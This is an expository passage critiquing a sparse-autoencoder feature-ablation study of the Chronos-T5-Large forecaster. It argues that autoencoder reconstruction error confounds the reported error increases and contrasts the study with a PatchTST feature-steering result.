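If a display shows which part of a network is used, removing that part should affect the network's output. The TSViz filter-removal test checked this for single filters. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) applied the idea on a much larger scale to Chronos-T5-Large, a transformer forecaster with 710 million parameters. The model has no convolutional filters to remove, so Mishra trained sparse autoencoders with 8,192 features each on its layers, then removed one feature at a time and measured the forecasting error on electricity transformer data.

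| Layer of the encoder | Features removed, one at a time | Median increase in error | Largest increase | Error as more features go at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 to 21.54 |
| Middle | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 to 25.32 |
| Final | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 to 2.73 |
| Final, larger test | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 3.59 to 3.58 |

All 392 removals increased the error, which Mishra takes as confirmation that every tested feature matters to the forecasts. The last row casts doubt on this, because removing any one of the 200 features seems to add about 2.37 to the error, with hardly any variation, yet removing all 200 together changes nothing.

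The autoencoder is a likely reason. To remove a feature, the software replaces the layer's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of them, minus that feature. If the result is compared with the untouched forecaster, the measured increase includes the error the reconstruction adds, which is the same for every feature. The right-hand column supports this explanation. The untouched forecaster should have roughly the same error in each row, but the starting values range from 2.61 to 7.05, as they would if each already included a different autoencoder. Comparing every removal with the complete reconstruction would separate the effect of removing a feature from the effect of the reconstruction.

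A constant reconstruction error can't explain the results for the middle layer, where the largest increase is about 30 times the median. Some features there probably matter a great deal. But removing one feature raised the error by 38.61, while removing 64 together raised it by only 22.71. Either the features partly cancel each other out, or removing one alone produces activations that the later layers never received in training.

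Mishra also labelled the features by how closely they followed known patterns in artificial series, such as trends and level shifts. In the middle layer, 1,024 features followed upward shifts and only 45 followed seasonal patterns. He concludes that the forecaster relies on detecting abrupt changes. But he removed fewer than 1% of the features in that layer and doesn't say how he had labelled the ones whose removal did the most damage, so the link between the labels and the damage is untested.

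Yıldırım got a very different result with PatchTST, a much smaller transformer. He made the ten most active features five times as strong, and the forecasts moved by only about 0.03 standard deviations on average. The two studies used different networks, layers and interventions, so their results don't contradict each other. They show that a feature's activity is a poor guide to its influence. In a convolutional network, an analyst can intervene on the filters directly, without an autoencoder and its reconstruction error.
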